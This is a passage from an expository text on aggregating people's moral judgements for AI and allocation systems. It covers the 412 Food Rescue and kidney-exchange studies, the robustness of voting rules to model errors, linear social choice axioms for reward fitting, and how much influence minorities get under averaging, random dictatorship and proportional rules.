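Averaging is unnecessary when there are few voters and plenty of time. For the 412 Food Rescue system, Kahng and colleagues kept a separate model of each voter. These models used seven features of each possible recipient, such as its distance from the donor, and predicted pairwise judgements with about 90% accuracy. For every donation, the system predicts how each voter would rank hundreds of recipients and then combines the rankings.

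Kahng and colleagues wanted a rule that would usually give the same result with predicted rankings as with true ones. They represent prediction errors with the Mallows model, in which the probability of a predicted ranking is proportional to φᵏ, where k is the number of pairs it puts in the wrong order and φ is between 0 and 1. A higher φ means more errors. If φ is 0.25, a ranking with one pair reversed is a quarter as probable as the true ranking, and one with two pairs reversed is a sixteenth as probable. Each voter has their own true ranking, so real disagreement remains even if the predictions are perfect.

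The Borda count is robust to prediction errors. If two options' average scores are far enough apart, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. In Kahng and colleagues' simulations with 100 voters and 40 options, the Borda count never reversed a pair when φ was 0.3 or less, and at higher values the chance of a reversal fell quickly as the gap between the scores grew.

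Rules that follow pairwise majorities whenever these are free of cycles, such as Kemeny's and Copeland's, lack this protection. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* shows in its second theorem that, for any value of φ and any number of options from three upwards, there are always cycle-free profiles with large majorities where, given enough voters, prediction errors will almost certainly change the order of some pair.

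For example, suppose 55 of 100 voters rank X first and Y second among ten recipients, while the other 45 rank Y first and X last. X beats Y by 55 to 45. If φ is 0.25, the models reverse neighbouring recipients about 20% of the time but almost never reverse the first and last. About 11 of the 55 votes for X then switch to Y, and Y wins by 56 to 44. This can happen even if the models are 90% accurate overall, because that figure includes many easy comparisons between recipients that a voter ranks far apart.

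Small prediction errors don't change the Borda count's winner. With the true rankings, Y has 845 points and X has 495, and a few swaps between neighbours barely change these totals. But Y wins even when the predictions are perfect, although 55 of the 100 voters rank X first. Someone who wants the majority's choice therefore has a reason to improve the models, but not to switch to the Borda count.

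Pairwise majorities do much better when everyone is trying to identify the same true ranking. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah prove that rules based on pairwise majorities can then recover that ranking from a number of votes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. Errors around a single ranking tend to cancel, but in the example with X and Y, the errors all come from one camp and don't cancel.

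With two options, the Borda count and majority rule pick the same winner. If the models make mistakes equally often on both sides, they shrink the majority's lead but do not tend to reverse it. With a 10% error rate, a vote of 55 to 45 becomes 54 to 46 on average. But people with weak preferences are harder to predict than people with strong ones. Suppose 55 voters slightly favour staying on course and 45 strongly favour swerving. If the models misjudge a fifth of the first group and nobody in the second, swerving wins by 56 to 44, even if the original answers contained no mistakes.

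412 Food Rescue's system uses the Borda count, partly because it is easy to explain. It also gives the four groups of stakeholders different weights. This breaks anonymity, but the stakeholders consented to it by choosing the weights themselves.

### Kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) used people's moral judgements to break ties between plans that allow the same number of transplants.

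Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which features of patients ought to matter. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health. Another 289 people then compared eight types of patient in all 28 possible pairs, which produced 8,092 judgements. The researchers used everyone's answers to fit a single Bradley-Terry score to each type, rather than modelling each person.

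| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | None | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

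The types are in the order a Borda count would give, because everyone compared every pair and the scores rise with the number of comparisons each type won.

The ratio of two scores reflects how consistently people choose one type of patient over the other, not how much better they think it is to treat that type. In this form of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of preferring a type with score p to one with score q is p/(p + q), so a type that people prefer 90% of the time has nine times the other's score. If everyone agreed that a 30-year-old should come very slightly before a 31-year-old, they would choose the younger patient almost every time, and the ratio of the scores would be very large.

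The highest score in the table is about 360 times the lowest. If an algorithm treated the scores as the value of each transplant, it could give up 300 transplants for the lowest-scoring type of patient to perform one for the highest-scoring type. Freedman and colleagues prevent this by using the scores only as a tie-breaker.

The sizes of the scores can still matter in a tie. A plan that treats one patient of the highest type and one of the lowest has a total score of 1.003, so it beats a plan that treats two patients of the second-highest type, which has 0.472. If the scores fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, the totals would be 1.993 and 1.998, and the second plan would win. Freedman and colleagues tried these evenly spaced scores in simulations of five years of matching and found very little difference in who received a kidney.

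The order of the types mattered much more. In the simulations, about 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. With the scores, patients of the highest-ranked type found a match nearly twice as often as patients of the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the effect was on patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match. Freedman and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would need to involve doctors, patients and other stakeholders in setting the scores.

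A single set of scores always favours a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks over one who drinks heavily, although some participants chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) therefore fits a distribution of weight vectors and draws a new one whenever a patient and donor join the exchange. In simulations, the patients who received kidneys under this method ranked higher in the drawn preferences, on average, than those selected using the single set of scores. This improvement is largely built in, because the algorithm optimises for the same preferences used to evaluate it. Random draws give less common views some influence, but they also make a patient's priority depend partly on luck.

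## How well can majority verdicts be explained?

A voting system can be interpretable in two senses. If a hospital allocates kidneys by majority vote, a patient who is passed over may ask why this decision went against them, or what rule the hospital follows in all its decisions. The first question is very easy to answer, because the vote count explains the verdict. The second may be hard, because the verdicts on all possible dilemmas may not follow any rule short enough to read.

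### Explaining a single verdict

If five people vote three to two for staying on course, anyone with the ballots can recount them. The count also shows how many voters would have had to switch to change the result. At three to two, that number is one, and at five to nil it is three. Other methods are harder to check. Verifying a Kemeny ranking of ten options, for example, requires showing that none of the millions of other rankings agrees with more of the voters' judgements.

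In a virtual democracy, the ballots are models' predictions of how people would vote. Recounting them confirms only that the computer added correctly, so a patient still has to trust the models.

A vote count doesn't explain why the larger number should win. The proof of May's theorem can supply a reason, because it derives each verdict from the four conditions. Anyone who rejects a verdict must therefore reject at least one of the conditions, and can say which.

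The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) describes programs that justify collective decisions without relying on the procedure that produced them. One program searches for a justification by trying to satisfy many constraints at once. An argument based on conditions persuades only people who accept those conditions, so it will not satisfy someone who thinks that swerving should need more votes than staying on course.

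### When no set of weights fits the verdicts

Majority voting is a rule that anyone can write down, and a system that uses models of voters could publish all the models. For the Moral Machine, they would contain about 30 million numbers. People who ask for a readable rule usually want something much shorter, such as one weight per feature.

No such weights exist when the majority's verdicts form a cycle, as they did when Ida, Jon and Kim voted on kidney policies. A more elaborate formula would not help either. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains that whatever single score each option receives, the score differences around a cycle add up to zero, so they cannot all be positive.

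Sometimes no weight vector can reproduce all of the majority's verdicts, even when the verdicts contain no cycle. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three voters and seven options. Four policies are enough to produce such a case if Ida, Jon and Kim vote with the same weights as before.

| Policy | Priority for the young | Priority for long waits | Ida's score | Jon's score | Kim's score |
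|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Waiting | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.72 |

The mixture beats each of the other policies by two votes to one, and the others tie with one another. Yet no weight vector ranks the mixture first. Its features are a weighted average of the other policies' features (40% youth, 40% waiting and 20% lottery), so its score is the same average of their scores and can never exceed the highest of them. A weighted sum therefore cannot rank such a compromise first, even when a majority prefers it to each alternative.

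Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a test that covers both cases. For each verdict, subtract the loser's features from the winner's. Then try to multiply these differences by numbers that are zero or positive, and not all zero, so that the results add up to zero. Some weight vector reproduces all the verdicts if and only if this is impossible. For the cycle, multiplying each difference by 1 works. For the mixture's three victories, the multipliers 2, 2 and 1 work:

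2 × (−0.6, 0.4) + 2 × (0.4, −0.6) + 1 × (0.4, 0.4) = (0, 0)

A designer can fix the problem that the mixture poses by adding the product of the two priorities as a feature. This product is 0.16 for the mixture and zero for the other policies, so a positive weight on it alone matches every verdict, including the ties. Nasipuri and colleagues instead allow each option its own adjustment to its score, and look for the weights that require the smallest total adjustment. This gives a rule with exceptions, and the size of the exceptions measures how far the majority's views are from any simple rule. Neither method works for a cycle unless the designer first discards one of the verdicts.

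### Choosing weights that respect majorities

Ge and colleagues introduced the name linear social choice for the task of combining many people's weight vectors into one. In their model, each voter ranks a fixed list of options by a weighted sum of features, and the aggregation rule must return a ranking that some weight vector produces. They ask whether such a rule can meet two conditions:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the result.
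- Pairwise majority consistency: if a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, and some weight vector produces that ranking, the rule returns it.

The condition about majorities is modest, since it requires nothing when the majorities form a cycle or when no weight vector fits them, as with the mixture.

The usual way to fit one weight vector to many people's answers fails both conditions. This method pools the answers and finds the weights with the smallest total loss, where the loss for each answer depends on how far the weights favour the option that the person rejected. In the Bradley-Terry model, the loss is ln(1 + eᵈ), where d is the rejected option's score minus the chosen option's. Theorem 3.1 in the paper covers every loss function that can fall below its value at d = 0 and is either strictly convex (its slope always increases) or convex and never decreasing. Nasipuri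 and colleagues found an incorrect value in the proof, but say that correcting it does not affect the theorem.

The original counterexample has six options, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. Suppose five people rank four organisations that could receive a food donation. Three favour large organisations and care twice as much about need as about size. The other two care only that the organisation is small.

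| Recipient | Size | Need | Three voters: weights (1, 2) | Two voters: weights (−1, 0) | Fitted weights (0.2, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantry | 3 | 2 | 7 | −3 | 0.8 |
| Shelter | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 0.6 |
| School | 1 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Clinic | 0.999 | 1.001 | 3.001 | −0.999 | 0.2999 |

All five people prefer the clinic to the school, but the Bradley-Terry fit puts the school first. It also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the weights (1, 2) would have reproduced every majority verdict.

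This happens because the weights are fitted to the size of each majority. The same three of the five voters prefer the pantry to the shelter and the shelter to the school, so the fit needs similar gaps between the scores. With the weights (1, 2), the gap between the shelter and the school is three times the gap between the pantry and the shelter. The pantry and the shelter differ only in size, so the fit shifts weight towards size. The school and the clinic are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds almost nothing to the loss.

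Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both still fail with more flexible formulas, where the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with only three voters and two features. They also show that weighted sums can satisfy Pareto optimality in an idealised case where the comparisons point in all directions equally often and the compared options are always the same distance apart, but pairwise majority consistency can fail even then.

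Ge and colleagues found that fitting the weights to the majority's verdicts, instead of to individual votes, does guarantee pairwise majority consistency. But they proved that any rule that uses only the winner of each pair must sometimes override a unanimous preference, because it cannot distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote.

The proposed rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, meets both conditions. Like Copeland's rule, it counts how many pairwise votes each option wins. It then fills the ranking from the top down, giving each place to the option with the most wins among those that some weight vector can put there, given the places already filled and every unanimous preference. A computer can do this quickly. The rule requires that each voter's ranking fit some weight vector, which may not be true of real people. It can also be awkward to explain when two groups merge. In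 one example, each group ranks option a first and b second, but the combined group ranks b above a.

Nasipuri and colleagues compared fitting methods on data from an experiment in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial combined 500 groups. The Bradley-Terry fit reversed about 23% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous, and their own method reversed about 2%. Both rates appear to come from the same answers the methods were fitted to, so the methods may make more errors on new cases. The weights were also hard to interpret. Each vector had 768 of them, for features that a language model computed and that have no plain meaning, so even a short rule based on these features would not help people understand a verdict.

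### Knowing the rule in advance

*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) defends a fixed weight vector because it makes explicit which weights will apply in every case. This has practical advantages over a vote on each case. Patients can work out their priority before a kidney becomes available. The public can object to a weight, such as one on social status, before it affects anyone. An official cannot quietly change the rule for a favoured patient.

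A fixed rule can also share influence less evenly than a method that adjusts its decisions from case to case. Baharav and colleagues found this when they selected voters who disagreed strongly and compared such a method with the angular mean, the best fixed rule they tested. The angular mean averages the directions of people's weight vectors.

A more basic limitation is that the weights explain what the system does, which may differ from what the majority wants. Averaging the weights of Ida, Jon and Kim gives a very readable rule that slightly favours both kinds of priority, but the rule reverses two of the three majority verdicts, and none of the voters agrees with it. A hospital could publish the rule as its policy, but would be wrong to call it the majority's view.

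### The same vote for opposite reasons

A vote count can settle a decision, but it doesn't show why people voted as they did. In the vote between policies A and B, Jon and Kim formed the majority for A. Compared with B, policy A gives less priority to young patients and more to those who have waited longest. Jon chose A only because it gives more priority to long waits. Kim dislikes both kinds of priority and chose A because it does less for the young, despite the extra priority for long waits. If the hospital announced that the majority chose A in order to reward waiting, it would misrepresent half of that majority.

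Some people care a great deal about the reasons behind a verdict. *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, includes a survey in which many users said that when the rationale for a judgement mattered to them, it was "essential" that an AI system reason as they do. That finding concerns cases where people already want a rationale, and some people may be content with a fair count of votes.

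Models of individual voters could supply some of the missing reasons. In a study of kidney decisions presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, Cousins and colleagues fitted models designed to be readable. Each model has a curve for every feature that shows how much each value adds to a patient's score. If a voter cares whether a patient has any dependents but not how many, the curve for dependents jumps between zero and one and then stays flat. The curve for one feature can also depend on the value of another.

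The data came from two groups, one of 15 people and one of 40, who repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The smaller group saw each patient's number of dependents, expected years of life gained, daily alcoholic drinks and past crimes. The larger group saw details including years on the waiting list and obesity. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model for each person using 70% of that person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 different splits.

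| Model | Accuracy, 15 people | Accuracy, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Readable curves | 90% | 90% |
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% |

For one participant, the curves suggested that dependents and drinking mattered most and that past crimes hardly mattered. Years of life gained mattered only for patients with no dependents. A weighted sum fitted to the same answers showed which features mattered most, but did not capture the interaction between life years and dependents. It was 76% accurate, compared with 78% for the curves.

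The gap is too small for predictive accuracy to show much about which model describes how the participant really thinks. Better evidence comes from simulated decision-makers, whose rules the researchers knew. One simulated person gave a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, and the fitted curve rose at about that value. But nobody has yet tested whether real people recognise themselves in their curves or understand other people's. Cousins and colleagues say that this will require studies with users.

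### What remains readable when models vote

Majority verdicts are not readable in the way each voter's model is. Forty people's models with five features each contain at least 200 curves, and there may be no single set of curves that describes how the majority votes.

A hospital can still explain a single verdict in terms of the patient's own features. Suppose five models compare two patients, and each switches to the first patient once that person has waited long enough. They switch when the first patient has waited 1, 2, 4, 6 and 9 years longer than the second, so the majority switches at four years, the middle value. The hospital can tell a patient who lost after waiting three years longer that one more year would have changed the result. This works whenever a longer wait never counts against a patient in any model.

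The explanation holds only for that pair of patients. If their ages were different, the five values would change, and the middle one might belong to another voter. So there may be no fixed number of years on the waiting list that makes up for a ten-year difference in age. A single weight vector would provide such a number, which is a large part of its appeal.

Errors in the models also affect the reasons given for a verdict. At 90% accuracy, about four of 40 models would vote differently from the people they represent. The verdict may stay the same if the errors cancel out, but an explanation that quoted those four models would credit people with reasons for votes they would not have cast.

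### Naming the voters responsible

Another kind of explanation identifies who brought the result about. Dong and colleagues require this in their study of which options a group should accept. They formalise it with a witness function, which takes an option and the voters' answers and returns a list of sets of voters. If the list is empty, the group accepts the option. Otherwise the group excludes it, and each set on the list, called a witness, is jointly responsible for the exclusion.

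Majority verdicts can be explained well by naming a witness, meaning a group of voters whose ballots are enough to guarantee the result. If staying on course beats swerving by three votes to two, the three people who voted to stay on course are the witness against swerving. Their ballots are a complete explanation, because the result would be the same however the other two voted. At four to one, any three of the four majority voters are a witness, so the same verdict has several such explanations.

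A witness function guarantees that someone is accountable, but it doesn't restrict who may exclude an option. Even a rule that gave one person a veto over everything would have clear witnesses. Dong and colleagues therefore also require that whether a group is a witness depends only on its own members' answers, and that a united minority can exclude some of the options it finds most harmful. Two more conditions cover how witnesses respond to changes in the answers. A rule that meets all four must exclude at least the options excluded by the veto core, a method that gives each group blocking power in proportion to its size.

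Naming witnesses can conflict with the secret ballot. A hospital that told a patient which three committee members were responsible might expose them to pressure or revenge. If it said only that there were three, it would again be reporting just the count. In a virtual democracy, the people named might never have heard of the case. Naming a witness also leaves out the voters' reasons. Jon and Kim together are the witness against policy B, although they disagree about what is wrong with it. Dong and colleagues leave it to future work to generate explanations automatically and to test how plausible people find them.

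## How often does a minority prevail, and can its share be made proportional?

Suppose a population consists of two groups whose members always agree with each other, one with 70% of the people and one with 30%. Under majority rule, the 30% lose every contested case, meaning every dilemma on which the two groups prefer different options. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) point out in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* that even a fixed bloc of 51% decides everything, and that the other 49% can at most break ties.

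The 30% minority may still get the result it wants quite often, because people agree about many dilemmas. If the groups disagree on half of all cases, the minority gets its preferred option in the other half, but in none of the contested cases. How often a group gets its preferred option across all cases measures how well the decisions fit its views, while how often it does so in contested cases measures its influence. Researchers who study proportionality, the demand that a group's influence match its size, do not all use the same measure, and some rules look fair by one measure and unfair by the other.

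### When most voters lose most of the time

Majority rule can also leave most people on the losing side in most votes, as the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976. Suppose five people vote on whether a hospital should give priority to each of three kinds of kidney patient.

| Voter | Young patients | Patients with dependents | Patients with long waits | Votes won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
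| Ana | Yes | No | No | 1 of 3 |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Cleo | No | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Elif | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each priority passes by three votes to two, yet Ana, Ben and Cleo, a majority of the voters, are each outvoted on two of the three priorities. Nine of the 15 individual answers are on the winning side, but Dev and Elif gave six of them.

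Anscombe's paradox requires fairly close votes. It arises when more than half of the voters lose more than half of the time, so more than a quarter of all individual answers must be on the losing side. The mathematician Carl Wagner showed in 1983 that the paradox cannot occur if the winning sides contain at least three-quarters of the voters on average.

Any two of Ana, Ben and Cleo agree on only one question, so the three are not a minority in the usual sense. They have no shared set of policies that the hospital could sometimes adopt to compensate them. If it dropped the priority for long waits, four people would get their way on two questions each, but Cleo would get her way on none. The 30% in the opening example, by contrast, agree on everything and always lose together.

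### How much influence averaging gives a minority

The system that Noothigattu and colleagues built averages people's weight vectors instead of counting votes, so a minority has some influence on the result. Feffer and colleagues calculated how much, using a model in which everyone in a group has the same weight vector. Every vector has length 1, so that no group gains influence by having larger weights. They also assume that the difference between the two options in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction.

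Suppose 70% of voters have Jon's weights, (0, 1), and care only about long waits, while 30% have Ida's, (1, 0), and care only about the young. Their average weights are (0.3, 0.7). A case is contested if one policy does more for the young and the other does more for people with long waits. Ida's group wins a contested case only if the difference in priority for the young is more than 7/3 times the difference in priority for long waits. On a graph with one difference on each axis, the contested cases in which a given policy is better for the young span 90 degrees. Ida's group wins in 23.2 of those degrees, or about 26%.

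The same reasoning works for any two groups. A person prefers the first option when the difference between the options lies within 90 degrees of that person's weight vector. If two vectors are φ degrees apart, they give opposite answers in two wedges of φ degrees each, out of the full 360. They therefore disagree on a share φ/180 of all cases. Let φ be the angle between the two groups' vectors and ψ the angle between the majority's vector and the average. The average lies between the two groups' vectors, so whenever it goes against the majority, it agrees with the minority. This gives

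minority's share of contested cases = (ψ/180) / (φ/180) = ψ/φ

If the minority makes up a share α of the population, basic trigonometry gives ψ:

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The table shows the results for a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Cases that are contested | Minority's share of contested cases | Minority's share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 88% |
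| 60° | 33% | 28.3% | 76% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% | 47% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 27% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30% of contested cases, and it wins the fewest when disagreement is greatest. If the vectors are directly opposed, they partly cancel, and the remainder points in the majority's direction.

A group can get 30% of all cases and still have no influence, because that share includes cases where both groups agree. With a separate majority vote on each case, the minority never wins a contested case, but it still gets at least 30% of all cases until the vectors are 126 degrees apart. Averaging keeps the minority's share at 30% or more until about 146 degrees, so it looks much better by this measure than it does on contested cases alone.

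Real groups are not uniform, and real dilemmas do not point in every direction equally often. Feffer and colleagues use uniform groups to make the effect easy to see, and say that variation within the groups would not remove it. The assumption about dilemmas affects the exact figures more. If policies that do more for the young usually do less for people with long waits by about the same amount, the differences will rarely reach the 7/3 threshold, and Ida's group will almost never win. If one difference is often much larger than the other, her group may win more than 26% of the time.

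### Exaggerating to win

When a system averages weights, a majority has more to gain from exaggeration than a minority does. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report a vector that makes the average match the direction of its true preferences, whatever the minority reports. In the example, Jon's group can report roughly (−0.43, 0.90) instead of (0, 1), pretending to believe that youth counts against a patient. The average is then 0.3 × (1, 0) + 0.7 × (−0.43, 0.90), or about (0, 0.63), so the collective rule gives no weight to youth and Ida's group wins no contested case.

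Ida's group cannot improve on this by lying in return. A minority with a share α of the population can turn the average away from the majority's report by at most the angle whose sine is α/(1 − α), which is 25.4 degrees for a minority of 30%. Jon's group has moved its report by exactly that much, and the honest report from Ida's group already turns the average by the maximum in the direction Ida's group wants.

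The two reports form a pure equilibrium, meaning that neither group chooses its report at random and neither can do better by changing only its own report. In any pure equilibrium the majority wins every contested case, because otherwise it could do better by restoring its own vector.

A pure equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true vectors is less than 180 degrees minus the minority's maximum pull. That limit is 154.6 degrees for a minority of 30% and about 125 degrees for a minority of 45%. At wider angles, the groups are so nearly opposed that the minority can gain by pulling the average to either side. Whichever way the majority leans to compensate, the minority can switch to the other side, so the reports never settle.

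The analysis treats each group as one player. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members need not conspire, as long as they know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. However, one person among 1.3 million has almost no effect on an average and little reason to work out the best lie. Moral Machine visitors also judged individual cases instead of reporting weights. Misreporting seems a greater danger in a committee of a few dozen people, or when a campaign tells its supporters how to answer.

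Taking medians prevents this kind of lying without helping the minority. If the system sets each feature's weight to the middle value of everyone's weights, no single voter can gain by misreporting. But if 70% of voters share a vector, the middle value is theirs for every feature, so the minority loses every contested case even when everyone is honest.

### Should a minority win its share?

Whether 30% of voters should win 30% of contested cases depends on the purpose of the vote. If votes are evidence of what is right, proportionality is hard to defend. Under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, a 70% majority of a large population is almost certainly right, so following the minority in three cases out of ten would mean choosing the option that is almost certainly wrong. Someone who suspects that the majority shares a prejudice may distrust its verdicts, but that suspicion is no reason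 to think the minority is right exactly 30% of the time.

Proportionality makes more sense if voting is a fair way for people who disagree to act together. People who lose one vote can accept that they had the same say as everyone else, but this is harder for people who know before every vote that they will lose. A defender of majority rule can answer that this minority is free to persuade others, and that some views deserve to keep losing. If 30% of voters think that a homeless person's life matters less, few people would want self-driving cars to be programmed to follow this view in 30% of the relevant accidents.

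Proportionality also leaves more votes on the losing side. When the 70% win every contested case, 70% of all votes in those cases are on the winning side. If the groups win in proportion to their sizes, the figure is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58%. The figure is the same however the victories are shared out in that proportion, but it counts every victory equally. A method could therefore recover some of the loss by letting each group win the cases it cares about most.

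### Drawing a voter at random

Random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows that person's preference, is the simplest way to give a minority its share. If the system makes a new draw for each dilemma, the 30% minority wins about 30% of contested cases, whatever the angle between the groups. Out of 100 such cases, it would win between 21 and 39 about 95% of the time. If the system instead draws one person and follows them in every later case, the minority's expected share is still 30%, but it has a 30% chance of winning every contested case and a 70% chance of winning none.

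Under random dictatorship, nobody has a reason to lie, since a person's ballot matters only if the system draws it, and it then decides the case. But Allan Gibbard, who studied such rules in the 1970s, found them unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should settle momentous social decisions. Feffer and colleagues suggest that the ethics of driverless cars may be such a decision. If one voter in a thousand would protect a car's passengers at any cost, the car will do so in about one contested accident in a thousand, even though everyone else objects.

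Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the total benefit to voters can also be an arbitrarily small fraction of what another rule would achieve. The worst cases arise when a small group cares intensely about something that most people mildly oppose, because the draw then usually follows the majority's mild preference. The loss was limited in the four datasets they examined, which covered kidneys, food donations, Moral Machine dilemmas and answers from language models.

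Freedman's kidney exchange uses chance in a more limited way. It draws weight vectors at random only to break ties between plans with the maximum number of transplants, so the draws never reduce the number of transplants. To measure their effect, Freedman used each drawn vector to rank the eight types of patient from 1 (the favourite) to 8. Across 50 simulated runs, the median of the average rank among patients who received kidneys was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with one fixed set of scores and 4.06 with no preferences. These figures do not show that each group of voters got its proportional share. The vectors came from a bell curve fitted to the answers of online workers, so a drawn vector need not match any real person's view.

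Ordinary methods for training language models may already resemble random dictatorship. Developers often fit a single model to the pooled comparisons of many people, called labellers. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, each person benefits as much, on average, from the trained model as from a system that draws a labeller for each question and follows their choice. Each person's utility must be a weighted sum of features, the training questions must be distributed like the questions the model is later asked, and the model must choose at random with the probabilities it has learned. If the labellers are also perfectly consistent and each supplies the same share of the answers to every question, the average benefits are exactly those of random dictatorship.

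This result covers average benefits, so it does not guarantee a minority 30% of contested cases. It also depends on the model choosing at random. If the model learns to give the majority's answer a probability of 70% but always outputs the likelier answer, it never chooses the minority's. Even when the equivalence holds, a group's influence depends on how many labels it supplies, not how many people it has. With the Moral Machine's raw answers, the countries with the most respondents would have the most influence, whatever their populations.

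### Keeping count of past wins

Groups can also share victories without a lottery if the system keeps a record of who has won before. Chandak and colleagues study rules for a series of decisions in which each voter approves one or more options every time. They want any group of like-minded voters to approve a fair share of the decisions, without anyone defining the groups in advance. A group that makes up 30% of the voters and agrees in every case should approve at least 30% of the decisions, rounded down to a whole number. If it agrees in only half of the cases, the guarantee falls to 15%.

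One of the rules, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed for parliamentary elections in 1894. Each decision creates one unit of load, which the rule divides among people who approve the decision. The rule chooses the option that minimizes the highest total load any of those people would then carry. This makes it harder for people who have often won to win again.

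| Contested case | Load per person if the seven win | Load per person if the three win | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.33 | The seven |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.33 | The three |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.67 | The seven |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.67 | The three |

After ten cases the seven have won seven times and the three have won three times.

Proportional Approval Voting, based on an idea that the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele published in 1895, considers all the cases together. A voter's first win is worth one point, the second half a point, the third a third of a point, and so on. The rule picks the series of decisions with the most points in total. For a majority of seven voters, a seventh win adds 7 × 1/7 = 1 point and an eighth adds 7/8. For a minority of three, a third win adds 3 × 1/3 = 1 point and a fourth adds 3/4. In ten contested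 cases, the total is highest when the majority wins seven and the minority wins three.

The Method of Equal Shares gives every voter the same budget of virtual money. Each decision has a fixed price, which the supporters of the chosen option pay. The rule picks the option that keeps the largest payment by any one voter as small as possible.

These rules need different amounts of information. Sequential Phragmén can decide each case as it arises, the Method of Equal Shares must know how many cases there will be, and Proportional Approval Voting must know everyone's preferences in every case from the start. A car cannot know all that in advance, but a hospital that adopts a package of policies might. In return, Proportional Approval Voting gives the strongest guarantee, which is that at least one member of the group approves the group's full share of decisions. Sequential Phragmén ensures only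 that some member approves each of those decisions, and it may be a different member each time.

All these guarantees apply to a share of all decisions, including those on which everyone agrees, so they can leave a minority without influence. Suppose contested and uncontested cases alternate. After the seven win a contested case, each of them has a load of 0.14 and the three have none. Everyone approves the next decision, and Sequential Phragmén places most of its load on the three, bringing all ten people to 0.20. Because the loads are now equal, the seven win the next contested case, and the pattern repeats. The three approve half of all decisions, well above their guarantee of 30%, but never win a contested one. Proportional Approval Voting gives the same result.

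A designer could avoid this by leaving uncontested cases out of the record. That is easy with two united groups but harder when voters hold many different views, because somebody disagrees with almost every decision. These rules also don't necessarily help the voters in Anscombe's paradox. Proportional Approval Voting returns the same three verdicts as majority rule when applied to the answers of Ana, Ben, Cleo, Dev and Elif.

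Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine dataset, with countries as voters. They fitted one preference model to each of the 197 countries that had more than 100 answers. They created 100 decisions with 100 options each, and had every country approve the option its model ranked highest. For comparison, they trained a single model on 100 answers from each country.

The single model chose the same option as a simple count of approvals in 84% of the decisions. Giving every country an equal share of the training data therefore did not give them equal influence. The proportional rules made the number of decisions that each country approved much more equal, and countries near the bottom of the distribution did better.

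The researchers chose options on which the countries disagreed, because randomly chosen options usually produced very similar preferences. The test therefore shows what the rules do when countries disagree, not how often they disagree about driverless cars. It used 100 options per decision instead of two, and gave each country one vote regardless of its population.

Real ballots provide some evidence of how much proportionality reduces the number of results the average voter approves. Chandak and colleagues collected voting records from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people voted on many offices and yes-or-no proposals at once. Proportional Approval Voting would have spread the victories more equally than the actual method, which picks the most popular option each time, and the average voter would have approved almost as many results. The drop was much smaller than the fall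 from 70% to 58% in the example with two united groups, probably because real voters form different coalitions on different questions.

No proportional rule of this kind is strategyproof in general. Since only supporters bear the load of a decision, a voter may gain by opposing an option that will win anyway and saving their influence for later cases. The order of the cases can also change the results. A patient who is denied a kidney because the other group of voters was due a win could complain that the decision wasn't based on anything about either patient. Like random dictatorship, these rules may treat two identical cases differently.

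### The angular mean

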